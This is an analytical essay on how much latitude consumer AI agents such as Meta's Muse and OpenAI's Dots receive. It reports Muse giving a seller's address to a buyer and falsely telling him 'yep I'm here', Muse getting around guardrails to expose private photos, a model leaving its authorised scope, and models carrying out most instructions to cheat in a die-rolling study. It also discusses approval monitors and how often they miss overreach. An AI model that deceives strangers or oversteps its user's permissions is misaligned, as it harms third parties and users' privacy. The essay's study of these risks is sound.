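External harm is loss that falls on neither the agent's user nor its developer. In late September 2026, Matt Robb, who reviews technology in Toronto, let Muse manage his Facebook Marketplace listings as an experiment. *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house* (Sataua, 2026) reports that a stranger was outside his home within a day. Muse had given the address to one buyer in a chat and hadn't posted it publicly, although Engadget later wrote that Muse had leaked a user's address online.

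Muse reportedly agreed to sell the keyboard for 15 Canadian dollars, according to The Free Press Journal's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Acts On Its Own, Shares Seller's Address*. The buyer, Usman, drove for half an hour to get there, TechRadar's *‘You gotta never do that again’* reports. According to Bot Mutiny's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Shared a Seller's Home Address* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report, he arrived with his wife and daughter and texted that he was there. Muse replied "yep I'm here!" although Robb was out, and Usman left after 20 minutes. He had thought he was writing to Robb the whole time.

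Robb says he entered his address as the pickup location but never allowed Muse to give it to buyers. Narváez reports in *Muse, IA de Meta, reveló la dirección de un usuario* that Meta said it was examining its records, and that in similar cases it had investigated, Muse had acted on instructions and consents that users had recorded. Both accounts could be true if Robb assumed the agent would ask before using his address, while the software treated the entry as permission. That wouldn't explain why Muse told the buyer that Robb was at home.

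Usman lost an evening, and Robb lost some privacy and got a negative rating. Robb can sell the keyboard to someone else, but he can't take back his address. Ebrahim Bagheri, a professor at the University of Toronto, told Sataua that people can later withdraw an agent's access to their data, but there is "no taking back" what it has already seen.

An approval step that showed Robb the buyer's name, the time and the address would very likely have prevented this, because he knew he wouldn't be home. A spending limit wouldn't have helped, since Robb was the seller and the amount was tiny. One incident among more than 10 million accounts doesn't show how often such things happen. Robb also publishes reviews for a living, and people with a smaller audience may have had similar trouble without anyone reporting it.

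### When the user gains from the harm

Robb didn't want Muse to mislead the buyer, but sometimes a user profits when an agent is dishonest. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) studied this with a die-rolling game. In the first experiment, 597 participants saw ten rolls of a die and earned one cent for each point reported, so they could make a little more money by lying. Some reported the rolls themselves and others had a simple program do it.

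| How the participant reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| In person | 95% |
| By writing a rule for each possible roll | About 75% |
| By choosing example data to train the program | About 50% |
| By setting a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

A second experiment, in which 801 participants could choose whether to delegate, gave very similar results. Köbis and colleagues suggest that people find it easier to cheat when they don't have to spell out the lie, as when they can turn a dial toward profit and leave the details to the program.

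Hands-off use resembles the dial, because the user sets a goal and doesn't choose the actions. But people instruct today's agents in sentences, and when participants wrote their instructions, only about 25% said they had asked for any cheating. They also didn't ask for significantly more cheating from machines than from other people. So the results for the dial probably overstate how much cheating ordinary requests to an agent would involve. A request such as "get me as much money back as you can" might fall between the dial and the written instructions.

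People and models differed much more in how often they obeyed instructions to cheat. GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each carried out 98% of the instructions to cheat as much as possible, and Llama 3.3 carried out 79%. In another experiment, participants declared earnings subject to a 35% tax that went to the Red Cross, so cheating took money from a charity. There the models obeyed about 60% of such instructions. People acting as agents obeyed only about 25% to 40% in the two games, even though refusing cost them money.

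A general reminder about honesty had little effect on most of the models in the die game. Adding an explicit ban on misreporting die rolls to the end of the user's instructions worked best, but a developer can't easily write such a ban for every errand in advance. The models are old, and newer ones may refuse more often, though in the die game GPT-4 responded better to warnings than the three newer models did.

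We can't expect an approval step to protect the Red Cross from a user who wants to cheat it. The step might still deter some people, because agreeing to "declare an income of $0" is closer to writing a dishonest rule than to turning a dial. Köbis and colleagues didn't test this, and their participants could gain only small sums. Agents can also harm strangers even when no one is dishonest. Afar notes that automated fare searches can tie up seats that other travellers want.

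### What safe latitude can mean

These cases suggest defining an agent's latitude as safe if it covers only actions where a mistake would do little harm or be easy to undo. The same agent can therefore have wide latitude for some actions and none for others. Engadget likewise distinguishes between giving an agent a credit card, giving it an email login and asking it for a daily news summary.

As a rough rule, the agent should ask if

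chance of a mistake × share of mistakes the user would catch × loss that remains after undoing it > cost of asking

Suppose the user takes one minute to read a request, which costs 50 cents at $30 an hour. If the agent makes a mistake 1% of the time and the user would catch 80% of those mistakes, asking is worthwhile when the remaining loss is above $62.50. The table applies this threshold to some invented errands and to Robb's keyboard.

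| Action | Amount of the deal | Loss if it's a mistake | Ask first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserve the Lisbon hotel with free cancellation | $630 | A few minutes to cancel | No |
| Buy the non-refundable fare | $620 | Up to $620 | Yes |
| Reorder the usual groceries | $80 | A few dollars of unwanted food | No |
| Give a buyer the seller's home address | 15 Canadian dollars | Hard to price and impossible to undo | Yes |

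A $62.50 limit based only on the amount of the deal would get three of these four cases wrong. It would require approval for the hotel and the groceries, and allow the agent to send the address without approval.

The loss has to include other people's losses as well as the user's. A user who counted only their own might let an agent invite ten buyers to collect the same item and sell it to whoever arrives first, which wastes the other nine buyers' trips. The rule also doesn't cover actions that an agent should refuse even if its user approves, such as claiming a refund for a parcel that did arrive.

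A fraudster can keep each charge just under the threshold, as with the firm's invoice limit, so a user also needs a limit on the day's total. The 1% in the example is a guess, and for a new task or an unfamiliar site it would be sensible to assume a higher figure and have the agent ask more often.

Some mistakes score low on the rule only because the user would rarely notice them, as with Gemini's missed fare. Free cancellation helps only if the user learns of the booking before the deadline, so an agent that acts without asking should still promptly report what it has done.

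## Why might competition give agents more latitude than is safe?

Fees, subscriptions and advertising give developers different reasons to add or remove approval steps. A broader argument is that competition will push developers to let agents act alone however they charge for them, because an agent that waits for a person will lose customers to one that doesn't. Most of the writers who developed this argument were thinking of far more powerful systems than a program that books hotels, but much of their economic reasoning applies to hotel bookings too. Latitude can be profitable without being excessive, however, so the argument also needs a reason why competition would push it beyond what is safe.

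### Why acting without a person pays

Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested in 2011 that advanced AI could remain a tool. A tool works out the best action but leaves a person to carry it out, just as Google Maps shows a driver a route. He thought a tool could be extremely useful and far safer than an agent.

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the independent writer Gwern Branwen gives two reasons why tools would lose to agents. Agents are better at getting things done, which is what people want (a driver wants directions only in order to arrive). Agents also become more intelligent, because a system that can act can choose what data to collect and learn from the results. The Go-playing program AlphaGo reached professional level by predicting human moves and became superhuman only after it started playing against itself. Branwen concludes that buyers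 will prefer agents unless agents are considerably worse.

Companies have a commercial reason to give agents more latitude partly because, as agents get faster, users account for more of the time a task takes. Under Amdahl's law, speeding up one step of a process helps less and less as the other steps come to dominate the total time. Suppose a booking takes 45 minutes of an agent's work and 15 minutes of its user's time for questions and approvals. The user accounts for a quarter of the hour. If a better agent does its part in five minutes, the user accounts for three-quarters of the remaining 20. Further improvements to the agent can save at most five minutes, but dropping the questions and approvals could save 15.

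A person in the loop can also make the result worse. Branwen describes "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mostly picked among the program's suggestions. By around 2007, games were increasingly decided by human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

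Chess is a favourable case for Branwen because winning is exactly defined for both player and program. The Lisbon traveller, by contrast, has information the agent lacks, such as how firm the dates are. A traveller also usually loses nothing if a booking takes an hour longer, whereas a trading firm can lose money in a fraction of a second. Branwen's point about learning has less to do with latitude, because a developer can let an agent learn by acting in thousands of simulated shops and still sell it with an approval step before payment.

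Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, treat agency as a matter of degree, with four marks:

- underspecification, when the system can reach a goal without instructions on how to do it;
- directness of impact, when its actions affect the world with no person in between;
- goal-directedness, when it acts as if it had a measurable objective;
- long-term planning, when its decisions depend on one another over a long period.

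"Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems" describes a property close to latitude, called directness of impact, which is the degree to which a system affects the world without human intervention. The paper predicts that companies that deploy more agentic systems than their competitors will make more profit, because such systems need less human labour and can find solutions that people would have missed. Its example of such a solution is AlphaGo's move 37 against Lee Sedol, which looked like a puzzling choice. AlphaGo needed freedom to search for that move, but a human operator placed its stones on the board, so the example doesn't show that a system must act unsupervised to provide this benefit.

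In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2022) argues that the main reason to build systems that plan ahead and understand their own strategic position is that they seem very useful for complicated goals, such as creating and selling a product. They may also be the cheapest way to automate a task that doesn't strictly need them. He compares this to a world where flammable wood is the only cheap material for tables, so people make flammable tables even if buyers would happily pay for fireproof ones. Similarly, a household may end up with an agent with very wide latitude because that is what the leading product offers.

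Carlsmith is more cautious than Branwen about how strongly competition favors agents. He thinks people have a poor record of predicting which human abilities a machine will need for a task. He also notes that a company could combine several narrow systems, with people doing some of the checking in between, though he expects pressure to automate those checks as the systems get faster. Branwen's reading list includes Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), which argues that narrow tools will outcompete agents economically.

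### Would failures hold developers back?

Carlsmith worries less about AI systems that obviously misbehave than about ones that perform well in tests, prove useful, and then misbehave in circumstances the tests didn't cover, because obvious failures drive customers away. If nobody could build planes that reliably stayed in the air, he writes, people would stop flying rather than keep dying in crashes. A cleaning robot that killed cats would be hard to sell, and an agent that booked the wrong airport one time in five would soon lose its users. Boeing bore an estimated $20 billion in direct costs after the crashes of its 737 MAX, and lost tens of billions more in cancelled orders. But an agent that sells things for a user could pass every test its developer thought of and still tell a stranger that the user is at home.

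Chan and colleagues agree that failures are a barrier to deployment but consider it weak compared with the hype and investment behind AI. They cite many earlier systems that companies deployed despite their failures. These cases show that harmful systems do reach the market, but not how often companies held something back, since unlaunched products leave few traces. They also warn that low-stakes decisions can add up. A single rent-setting algorithm may have contributed significantly to higher rents across the United States, although no individual recommendation would have looked alarming.

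In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) argues that natural selection will shape AI systems because they vary, some do better than others, and people copy the successful ones. He adds that natural selection tends to favour selfish behaviour, so the most influential agents will probably be selfish. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on his paper, uses "selfish" for traits that expand AIs' influence at the expense of humans, whether or not the AI intends harm.

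In a story that Hendrycks labels speculative, companies give their agents goals along with side-constraints such as "don't break the law". Some companies use a weaker version, "don't get caught breaking the law". Agents with the weaker constraint do better overall because they have the option of breaking the law when it helps, though they may seldom use it. A consumer example would be two refund agents, only one of which is willing to claim that a delivered parcel never arrived.

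Extra options, such as lying, help an agent only if other people don't react to them. If a shop learns that one brand of agent lies about parcels, it can reject all that brand's claims, and then the honest agent's users get their refunds faster. Selection also depends on buyers, and few would keep an agent that served itself at their expense. Hendrycks's argument is much stronger where dishonesty is hard to detect or where the victim isn't a customer.

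### A small model of latitude

Branwen and Chan et al. mostly show why giving agents latitude is useful. Developers will grant too much of it only if the people who choose it escape or overlook some of the resulting harm. Carlsmith states this condition directly and compares AI with carbon emissions, where the emitter suffers little of the damage.

The condition is easier to see in a small model, whose numbers are purely an illustration. Let *a* stand for an agent's latitude. It gives users a benefit of 10*a* and causes expected harm of 2.5*a*². The harm grows faster than the benefit because people hand over the safest jobs first, so each extra bit of latitude brings in riskier actions. The surplus for society is

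10*a* − 2.5*a*²

As latitude increases, the benefit grows at a rate of 10 per unit and the harm at a rate of 5*a* per unit. The surplus is largest where these rates are equal, at *a* = 2. At that point, the benefit is 20, the harm is 10, and the surplus is 10.

Now suppose users and their developer bear only half the harm, and the other half falls on strangers, such as a buyer who drives across town to an empty house. The combined surplus for users and their developer is then 10*a* − 1.25*a*², which is largest at *a* = 4.

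| Latitude | Benefit | Total harm | Surplus for users and developer, who bear half the harm | Surplus for society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2.5 | 8.75 | 7.5 |
| 2 | 20 | 10 | 15 | 10 |
| 3 | 30 | 22.5 | 18.75 | 7.5 |
| 4 | 40 | 40 | 20 | 0 |
| 5 | 50 | 62.5 | 18.75 | −12.5 |

If every developer offers a latitude of 2, one of them can attract customers by moving to 3. That developer and its users together gain 3.75, while strangers lose another 6.25. The others have to follow or lose business, and this continues until latitude reaches 4, where the total harm equals the total benefit.

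If users and the developer bear all the harm and know it, the same competition raises latitude only to 2. A developer that offered 3 would have a surplus of 7.5 to share with its users, while a rival offering 2 would have 10. Competition then protects users, because developers that grant too much latitude lose business, as do those that grant too little.

Removing competition wouldn't solve the problem either. Suppose one developer has the whole market, all its users are alike, and it can charge them exactly what the agent is worth to them. If half the harm falls on strangers, it would also choose 4, and it would keep the surplus of 20 as profit. In this model, harm to strangers causes the excess latitude, with or without competition.

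Harm that users bear but don't notice has the same effect. If they bear all of the harm but notice only half, they also choose 4, expecting a surplus of 20 but getting nothing. Shahidi and colleagues point out more generally that adopting agents can be rational for each person and still lead to a poor outcome overall, particularly where there are externalities, imperfectly aligned agents or unequal information.

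The outcome depends heavily on the share of harm that users and the developer bear and perceive. If that share is 80%, the market settles at a latitude of 2.5 and the surplus is 9.4, close to the best possible. If it is 40%, the market settles at 5 and society would be better off without agents. Published usage figures don't yet show where consumer agents fall between these cases.

### Racing, hidden risks and clean records

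In the model, developers choose latitude once and customers can switch freely. Real developers also have to decide when to release a new permission. Suppose two developers can each let their agents pay bills without asking the user, either now or after six months of testing. The table shows one developer's hypothetical profit in millions of dollars.

| | Rival tests first | Rival releases now |
|---|---|---|
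| Developer tests first | 10 | 4 |
| Developer releases now | 14 | 7 |

Each company earns more by releasing now, whatever its rival does. Both therefore release and earn 7, though each would have earned 10 if both had waited. Carlsmith describes how this can escalate, as one company's extra risk pushes its competitors to take more, which pushes the first company to take even more or drop out.

*Racing to the Precipice*, by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, models an extreme case of competition, in which several teams race to build the first transformative AI and each can go faster by skimping on safety. In the model, the danger can rise with the number of teams, the hostility between them, and how much they know about one another's capabilities.

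Consumer agents have no such finish line. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) point out in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that AI companies may instead be in a perpetual race to stay ahead, and that speed matters less if the first company to enter a market gains little from being first. Later entrants can copy the pioneer's research and learn from its mistakes. Muse came out about 20 months after Operator and still gained users quickly. Being early may matter more as agents build up memories that make their users reluctant to switch.

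Safety is also hard for buyers to observe. Askell and colleagues compare AI with aviation software, which passengers can't inspect. If customers can't tell which agent is safer, they won't pay more for it, and its developer can't recover the cost of making it safe. Users can't tell from their own error-free bookings either. Suppose one agent gets 1 booking in 1,000 wrong and another gets 5 in 1,000 wrong. After 100 bookings, the chance of having seen no errors is about 90% with the safer agent and 61% with the other. A developer with data on millions of bookings could easily tell the two apart.

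Even developers can misjudge the risk, and Carlsmith notes that a bad decision becomes more likely as more companies make the decision. If each of ten developers independently has a 10% chance of seriously underestimating the danger of a new permission, there is a 65% chance that at least one of them will. That developer will probably be the first to release an agent with the permission. Its agent will look the most convenient, and users who can't judge the danger may choose it for that reason.

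Supervision may also fade because nothing has gone wrong. Hendrycks expects people to check AI output carefully at first and then, after months or years without a correction, to stop checking for the sake of efficiency. Whether that is a mistake depends on how many tasks the AI has completed without a correction. In the earlier booking example, hands-off use was worthwhile at an error rate below about 2.1%. It takes 140 bookings in a row without a mistake to be 95% confident of that, or 35 years at four trips a year, and most people will stop checking long before then.

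A firm that has checked 2,000 invoices its agent processed in a month and found no errors can be about 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.15%, so it could reasonably check fewer. But that record covers only the agent as it was then and the kinds of invoices it handled, and a software update or a new kind of fraud can suddenly make the record useless.

### Trust, reputation and agreements

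Developers also have commercial reasons to be careful. Askell and colleagues summarise the standard economic view that customers who can see how safe a product is will pay less for an unsafe one or won't buy it. Unsafe products can also damage a company's reputation and lead to lawsuits and regulation. Sales of agents may depend mostly on trust, since people hand over access to their email and bank accounts before they know how well the agent works. Shahidi and colleagues expect strong demand for reliable information about agents' performance, including benchmarks, though they think users will rightly worry that developers game the benchmarks.

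Damage to its reputation can cost a developer money even when its agent harms strangers. If bad publicity cost the developer half as much as its agent's external harm, users and developer in the model would together bear 75% of the total harm. The market would then settle at about 2.7 instead of 4, and the surplus would rise from 0 to 8.9. The buyer at Matt Robb's door wasn't Meta's customer in that sale, but newspapers in several countries reported his wasted trip. Publicity works best against vivid mistakes that people can trace to a particular agent, and it will do much less about an agent that quietly favours whichever shop pays it most.

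Askell and colleagues also doubt that companies care only about profit, because the people who run and work for them often care how their products affect others. They treat pure profit-seeking as a worst case, and warn that assuming companies behave this way can help make it true.

Companies that would all prefer to be more careful can try to cooperate. Askell and colleagues name five conditions that make this easier: trust between developers, large shared gains from cooperating, small losses for a company that cooperates alone, little to gain from cheating, and large shared losses if everyone cheats. The release example shows how some of these work together. Suppose the developer that releases early while its rival tests earns 9 instead of 14, because it has to repair an untested product. Testing is now the better choice if the rival tests too (10 against 9), but not if the rival releases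 (4 against 7). If *p* is the chance that the rival will test, testing pays when

10*p* + 4(1 − *p*) > 9*p* + 7(1 − *p*)

which means *p* must be above 75%. If a company that tests alone earned 6 instead of 4, a chance above 50% would be enough. Developers can therefore make cooperation easier by reducing what a careful company loses when its rival goes ahead, as well as by building trust. Askell and colleagues suggest correcting exaggerated beliefs about the race, sharing research, opening development to outside oversight, and rewarding companies that keep to safety standards.

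Cooperation solves the racing problem better than the problem of external harm. Developers who agreed on the latitude that was best for themselves and their users would still choose 4 in the model, because strangers have no say in the agreement. Askell and colleagues believe that many companies want risks closer to what is best for society, and their proposal relies on this.

### Too little latitude

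Developers and firms can also be too cautious. If they act as though an agent did twice as much harm as it really does, the market in the model settles at a latitude of 1, where the surplus is 7.5, the same as at a latitude of 3. A complete ban gives a surplus of 0, the same as a latitude of 4. These exact matches come from the model's formula, but real bans and delays do harm too, for example by leaving refunds unclaimed and forms unfinished.

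The losses from an overly cautious agent rarely make the news. A developer whose agent sends $30,000 to the wrong account will be widely criticized, while one whose agent asks too many questions will only lose users slowly. Carlsmith suggests that self-driving cars may be "too safe" by the time they are common, if companies hold them back while worse human drivers stay on the road. Extra approval steps can also protect a developer more than its users, because the developer can say that the user agreed.

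Rothschild and colleagues expect most firms to keep agents in advisory roles until there are routine ways to monitor them, respond to failures and assign liability. They also argue that firms can keep their old processes only until a competitor shows that a redesigned one works better. Competition would therefore help where agents have too little latitude. The same pressure that moves a market from 2 to 4 when strangers bear half the harm moves it from 1 to 2 when people have been too cautious.

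### What would tell these accounts apart?

Rising latitude doesn't show that developers have become reckless. Suppose better models cut an agent's total harm in half, to 1.25*a*². The best latitude for society is then 4, with a surplus of 20. Someone who saw only that latitude rose from 2 to 4 couldn't tell this success from the failure described above. The two explanations do differ in their other predictions.

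| Explanation | What to look for |
|---|---|
| Agents have improved | Losses per task fall as latitude grows, including losses to strangers |
| Strangers bear the harm | Reliable error rates become public and users hardly change their behaviour |
| Users can't see the harm | Reliable error rates become public and users move to stricter agents or settings |
| Developers are racing | Approval steps disappear soon after a rival removes them, without better test results |
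| People have relaxed | Checks fade as time passes since the last incident, though the error rate stays the same |
| Developers were too cautious | Users who turn approvals off save time and losses barely rise |

Several of these explanations could be true at once, and improvements in agents would make them harder to tell apart. Comparing different actions by the same agent at the same time would help. A wrong purchase mostly hurts the user, who complains or leaves, while a misleading message to a stranger mostly hurts the stranger. If harm to people other than the user is the main problem, we would expect developers to keep approval steps for purchases longer than for messages, even where the two cause equally large losses. Muse, which asks before it buys but misled Robb's buyer, fits that pattern, though a single disputed incident proves little. A developer could count how often its agent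 misleads people other than its user and publish the figure beside the agent's rate of wrong purchases.

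## Have developers loosened their control of agents?

Developers have loosened some of their controls on consumer agents and kept others. The agents can reach far more of a person's accounts than they could in January 2025, and can work there while the person sleeps. But Muse and Dots still stop before spending the user's money, as Operator did.

### Approval rules from Operator to Dots

The table covers five agents for general errands, plus Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. Futurism's *OpenAI's New AI Agent Takes One Hour to Order Food* quotes OpenAI's rules for Operator and ChatGPT agent. Meta published the rules for Muse on its launch page, and TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026) summarises those for Dots. The Codex rules come from OpenAI's *权限*, the Chinese edition of its permissions page. The OpenClaw row is an inference from the fact that OpenClaw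 is open-source, so whoever runs it can change its code, including any approval step.

| Agent and release date | What it may do unasked | What needs the user's approval | Can the user switch approvals off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator, January 23, 2025 | Browse, click and type on websites | Any "significant action", such as placing an order. The user types passwords and card numbers | No |
| ChatGPT agent, July 17, 2025 | Research, read a calendar, filter search results | "Actions of consequence", such as purchases. It refuses banking tasks | No |
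| OpenClaw, January 30, 2026 (when it took that name) | Whatever its owner allows | Whatever its owner chooses | Yes |
| Muse, September 8, 2026 | "Low-risk" tasks, such as planning meals | Emails, purchases and other sensitive actions | Not for emails or purchases |
| Dots, September 29, 2026 | Background research with tools that can only read | Purchases. The user has to change passwords personally | Not for purchases, though OpenAI plans to allow approval in advance |
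| Codex, undated page | Read and edit files in its workspace, run routine commands | Using the internet or leaving the workspace | Yes |

The rule on purchases barely changed in the 20 months between Operator and Dots, but the rules on signing in loosened. Operator and ChatGPT agent both handed the browser to the user for passwords, so the user had to be present. According to Meta, Muse keeps passwords in secure storage and can use them without seeing them, so it can sign in while the user is away.

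Dots can also start work that nobody requested. Infobae's *OpenAI busca ampliar su nuevo asistente dots* (2026) reports that a Dot regularly reviews the information it has about its user, researches how it could be more useful and proposes something. OpenAI limits this research to tools that can't send messages, change connected apps or control a browser. In one example from OpenAI, an early tester's Dot found that he had forgotten to send an invoice, prepared it, and sent it after he approved.

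In July 2025, OpenAI's Niko Felix told Sherwood News that the company had trained ChatGPT agent to refuse high-risk tasks like banking "for now" (*OpenAI's new agent is here to help you buy tuxedos*). A year later, many Muse users were connecting their bank accounts. Reading a balance is much less dangerous than making a transfer, but it still gives the agent information it could pass on by mistake.

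OpenAI limits Codex by location rather than by type of action. Codex can edit any file in its workspace, a folder of project files, but needs permission to act outside it. This suits programming, where most mistakes are easy to undo. An email account has no equivalent workspace, because it holds receipts, medical letters and messages from friends together. Nobody can take back an email sent to the wrong person, either.

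Codex users who want fewer approval requests have two other modes. In one, a program reviews requests for extra access on the user's behalf. The other gives Codex full access. Users first have to enable these modes in the settings. This only adds them to a menu and doesn't change existing chats, so a user is unlikely to turn off approvals by accident.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives users a similar choice for an agent that works in a web browser. Its *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* lists three modes: the user approves each action, Claude reviews its own actions and asks when needed, or Claude skips all approvals. Its *Claude for Chrome permissions guide* describes a narrower permission, "Always allow actions on this site", under which Claude still asks before it downloads a file, enters potentially sensitive information or grants an authorisation. Anthropic advises using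 this setting only on sites the user completely trusts. This advice is harder to follow than it sounds, because a person may trust their webmail provider without trusting everyone who sends them email.

Approval steps also differ in how much the user sees. With ChatGPT Wallet, users can see the merchant, the items, the total, the card and any available shipping or recurring-payment terms before they agree, according to Tyagi's *OpenAI Introduces ChatGPT Wallet With Visa, Mastercard, Amex*. But Dots can also make approved purchases with cards saved on shops' own websites. Tom's Guide's *7 rules you should give your ChatGPT Dot* therefore recommends giving the agent one rule for all spending and telling it that a budget isn't permission to buy. The Lisbon user's "under $1,500" could be read as either a budget or permission to buy.

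### Muse's delay and launch

Meta modelled Muse on OpenClaw, according to *Meta launches AI agent that can access other apps to send emails*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. OpenClaw's users install the program themselves and are responsible for its settings. Meta wanted to offer much the same abilities to people with no technical experience, who are less likely to notice a dangerous setting.

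In April 2026, Meta delayed the release of Muse to make it more secure. Vishal Shah, its vice-president of AI products, said the extra work had brought Muse up to the company's minimum requirements, including those for safety, security, privacy and performance. Meta launched it in the United States on September 8. Shah said it was impossible to promise that Muse would never make a mistake.

Employees were still reporting failures that week, in internal posts that Reuters saw. One had asked Muse to watch for tickets that sell out quickly, but it stopped refreshing the page after about 15 minutes and silently ignored other errors. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, kept having to log back in. In a far more serious case, a user asked the agent to identify the toys in pictures from a child's birthday party, and it got around its guardrails and exposed the user's private iCloud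 photos.

Some employees were delighted. One called Muse "the third participant" in a three-week honeymoon in Indonesia because it was so useful for arranging itineraries and transport. The posts don't give a failure rate, and staff who test a product are supposed to look for faults. Still, people inside Meta knew about serious problems when Muse launched.

Meta relies on a second agent, Sentinel, to prevent failures like the exposed photos. Sentinel runs separately from Muse on the same virtual machine and must approve anything Muse does before it can reach the internet. It asks the user for permission when it judges that necessary. Because the two agents are separate, a web page that tricks Muse into sending out private data would also have to get the request past Sentinel.

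However, Sentinel can only compare an action with the permissions available to it. Matt Robb entered his address as a pickup location, and Muse gave it to a buyer. A second agent checking that message could easily have treated the address as information Robb wanted buyers to have. A separate checker probably helps more against manipulation than against a misunderstanding both agents share.

Meta has since offered Muse to more people without announcing looser rules for spending. In September it offered a version to small businesses with the promise "Nothing publishes, sends, or spends without your approval", quoted in Asianet Newsable's *Meta Expands Muse To Small Businesses*. In November it launched Muse in the United Kingdom and again said that purchases and emails need the user's approval, according to The Paypers' *Meta brings Muse AI agent to the UK with retail partners* (2026).

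The UK launch followed another round of complaints from employees. In one case, Muse delivered a message containing random bank account balances. In another, a staff member got a reminder to answer a relative's message on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Most of the problems reportedly came from a bug that Meta has fixed. The UK's data protection regulator said on November 24 that Meta had agreed to a voluntary monitoring and reporting scheme. If the regulator publishes what it learns, its findings would be better evidence of Muse's safety than a handful of leaked posts.

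Reuters also tested the approval rule independently, by giving Muse $200 in November to buy presents for five fictional relatives (*Can an AI shopping assistant make Santa's job easier?*, 2026). Muse asked for approval before it completed purchases, as Meta had promised. But it decided by itself to spend no more than $60 on athletic shoes, and then suggested only Skechers. It offered Nike and Adidas only after Reuters told it to raise the limit, although both brands sell plenty of shoes for less than $60. Muse couldn't pay without approval, but it had considerable latitude over which products its user got to choose from.

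### Dots, and the model OpenAI held back

On September 28, 2026, Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model hadn't reliably stayed within the scope its users had authorised. The next day, OpenAI announced Dots, which run on the earlier GPT-6 Astra.

According to TechSpot, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the new model had become more persistent at completing tasks and that the company had to balance this against unauthorised actions. Persistence is much of what users pay for, because an agent seeking a refund is of little use if it stops at the first refusal. But an agent that keeps trying may use a saved password that the user meant for something else, or message the shop's manager at home. OpenAI therefore gave up some persistence, at least for a time, although it would have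 made Dots more useful.

OpenAI presented Dots at DevDay, its annual conference, three weeks after the release of Muse, which had reached the top of Apple's free app chart. PYMNTS's *OpenAI’s Muse Rival Arrives Half-Baked* (2026) notes that voice commands failed during the live demonstration. That failure was embarrassing but not dangerous. Muse's success can't explain why OpenAI built Dots, because three weeks is far too short to build such a product. It may explain why OpenAI showed Dots before the voice commands worked reliably, but companies like to have something to announce at their conferences whether or not a rival has just released an app.

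The older model behind Dots isn't necessarily safe. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra* calls it the world's most "intelligent and aligned model", where "aligned" roughly means that it does what its developers and users intend. This is advertising, since OpenAI sells the model. GPT‑6 Astra may still follow instructions better than Operator's model did, which would justify giving it somewhat more latitude. The shelved model suggests that newer models don't automatically improve in this respect.

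OpenAI has also widened access to Dots faster than it did to Operator, its first agent. The company said it was releasing Operator slowly for safety, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Operator agent clicks, types and buys for you* (2025). Subscribers to the $20 plan waited about six months for Operator's abilities, which they got with ChatGPT agent, and nine weeks for Dots. The shorter wait could be reasonable, since OpenAI had learned a lot from its earlier agents by then. The first group of Dots users may also have been small because Dots are expensive to run, which has little to do with safety.

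The clearest sign of loosening came in October, less than a month after Dots launched. Alexander Embiricos, who leads OpenAI's product team for businesses, said people had criticised Dots for constantly asking permission. He called the initial settings very conservative and said the company would adjust them, Infobae reports.

Embiricos also said OpenAI needed to build "super granular" controls. At the time, Dots didn't accept read-only access to cloud storage, so a user who wanted a Dot to find one document also had to let it change or delete the others. Read-only access would reduce risk and make many approval steps unnecessary, because an agent that can't delete a file doesn't need to ask about deleting it. If OpenAI removes approval steps first and adds finer controls later, users will have less protection in the meantime than they had at launch.

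According to OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT*, users can set default permissions for their whole account before they connect a particular app. Someone who picks a permissive default with a calendar and a music service in mind may have forgotten it by the time they connect their medical records a year later.

### Approving nearly everything

Embiricos was describing an old complaint. Futurism reported in July 2025 that Operator's users had found it slow and disliked its requests for help with things it should have been able to do alone. Some data are now available on how people respond to such requests, mostly from Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers.

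In *Claude Code auto mode* (2026), Anthropic reported that users approve 93% of the permission prompts they see. This helps explain why people lose patience, though it doesn't prove that they approve without reading, since an agent that behaves well should get many approvals. Suppose an agent sends its user 100 requests, one of which would do damage. At 20 seconds each, reading them all to catch the bad one takes 33 minutes, which costs $16.67 at $30 an hour. If the damage would cost $10 to repair, the user is better off not reading.

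Many users will stop reading approval prompts and then want fewer of them, because the prompts only interrupt them. A developer that looks only at the approval rate may conclude that the prompts are useless, when the problem is that there were too many.

Removing the harmless requests can therefore improve supervision. If 80 of the 100 requests were trivial, such as requests to open a file, the developer could drop them. The user would then need less than seven minutes to read the other 20 and catch the bad one. That would cost $3.33, so it would now be worth doing to prevent $10 of damage. This works only if the developer can tell in advance which requests are trivial.

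Anthropic's auto mode uses a second model to compare the agent's next action with the user's request and block actions that seem to go beyond it. The second model isn't given the agent's own explanations, so they can't influence its decision. In Anthropic's tests, it wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions and missed 17% (about nine) of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

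Whether auto mode catches more bad requests than a person depends on how attentive the person is. A user who reads one request in four and never misjudges the ones they read will catch 25% of the bad ones, far fewer than auto mode. A careful user who reads every request should do better than auto mode. Anthropic says auto mode is an improvement for people who would otherwise skip permission checks, but not a replacement for careful human review where mistakes could have serious consequences. A developer that promotes automatic review to everyone could easily overlook that distinction.

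*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), also by Anthropic, found that new users of Claude Code let it work with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% among users with around 750 sessions. But the experienced users interrupted it more often, in about 9% of its turns (the stretches of work between one user message and the next), compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have stopped approving each action and started watching for problems instead.

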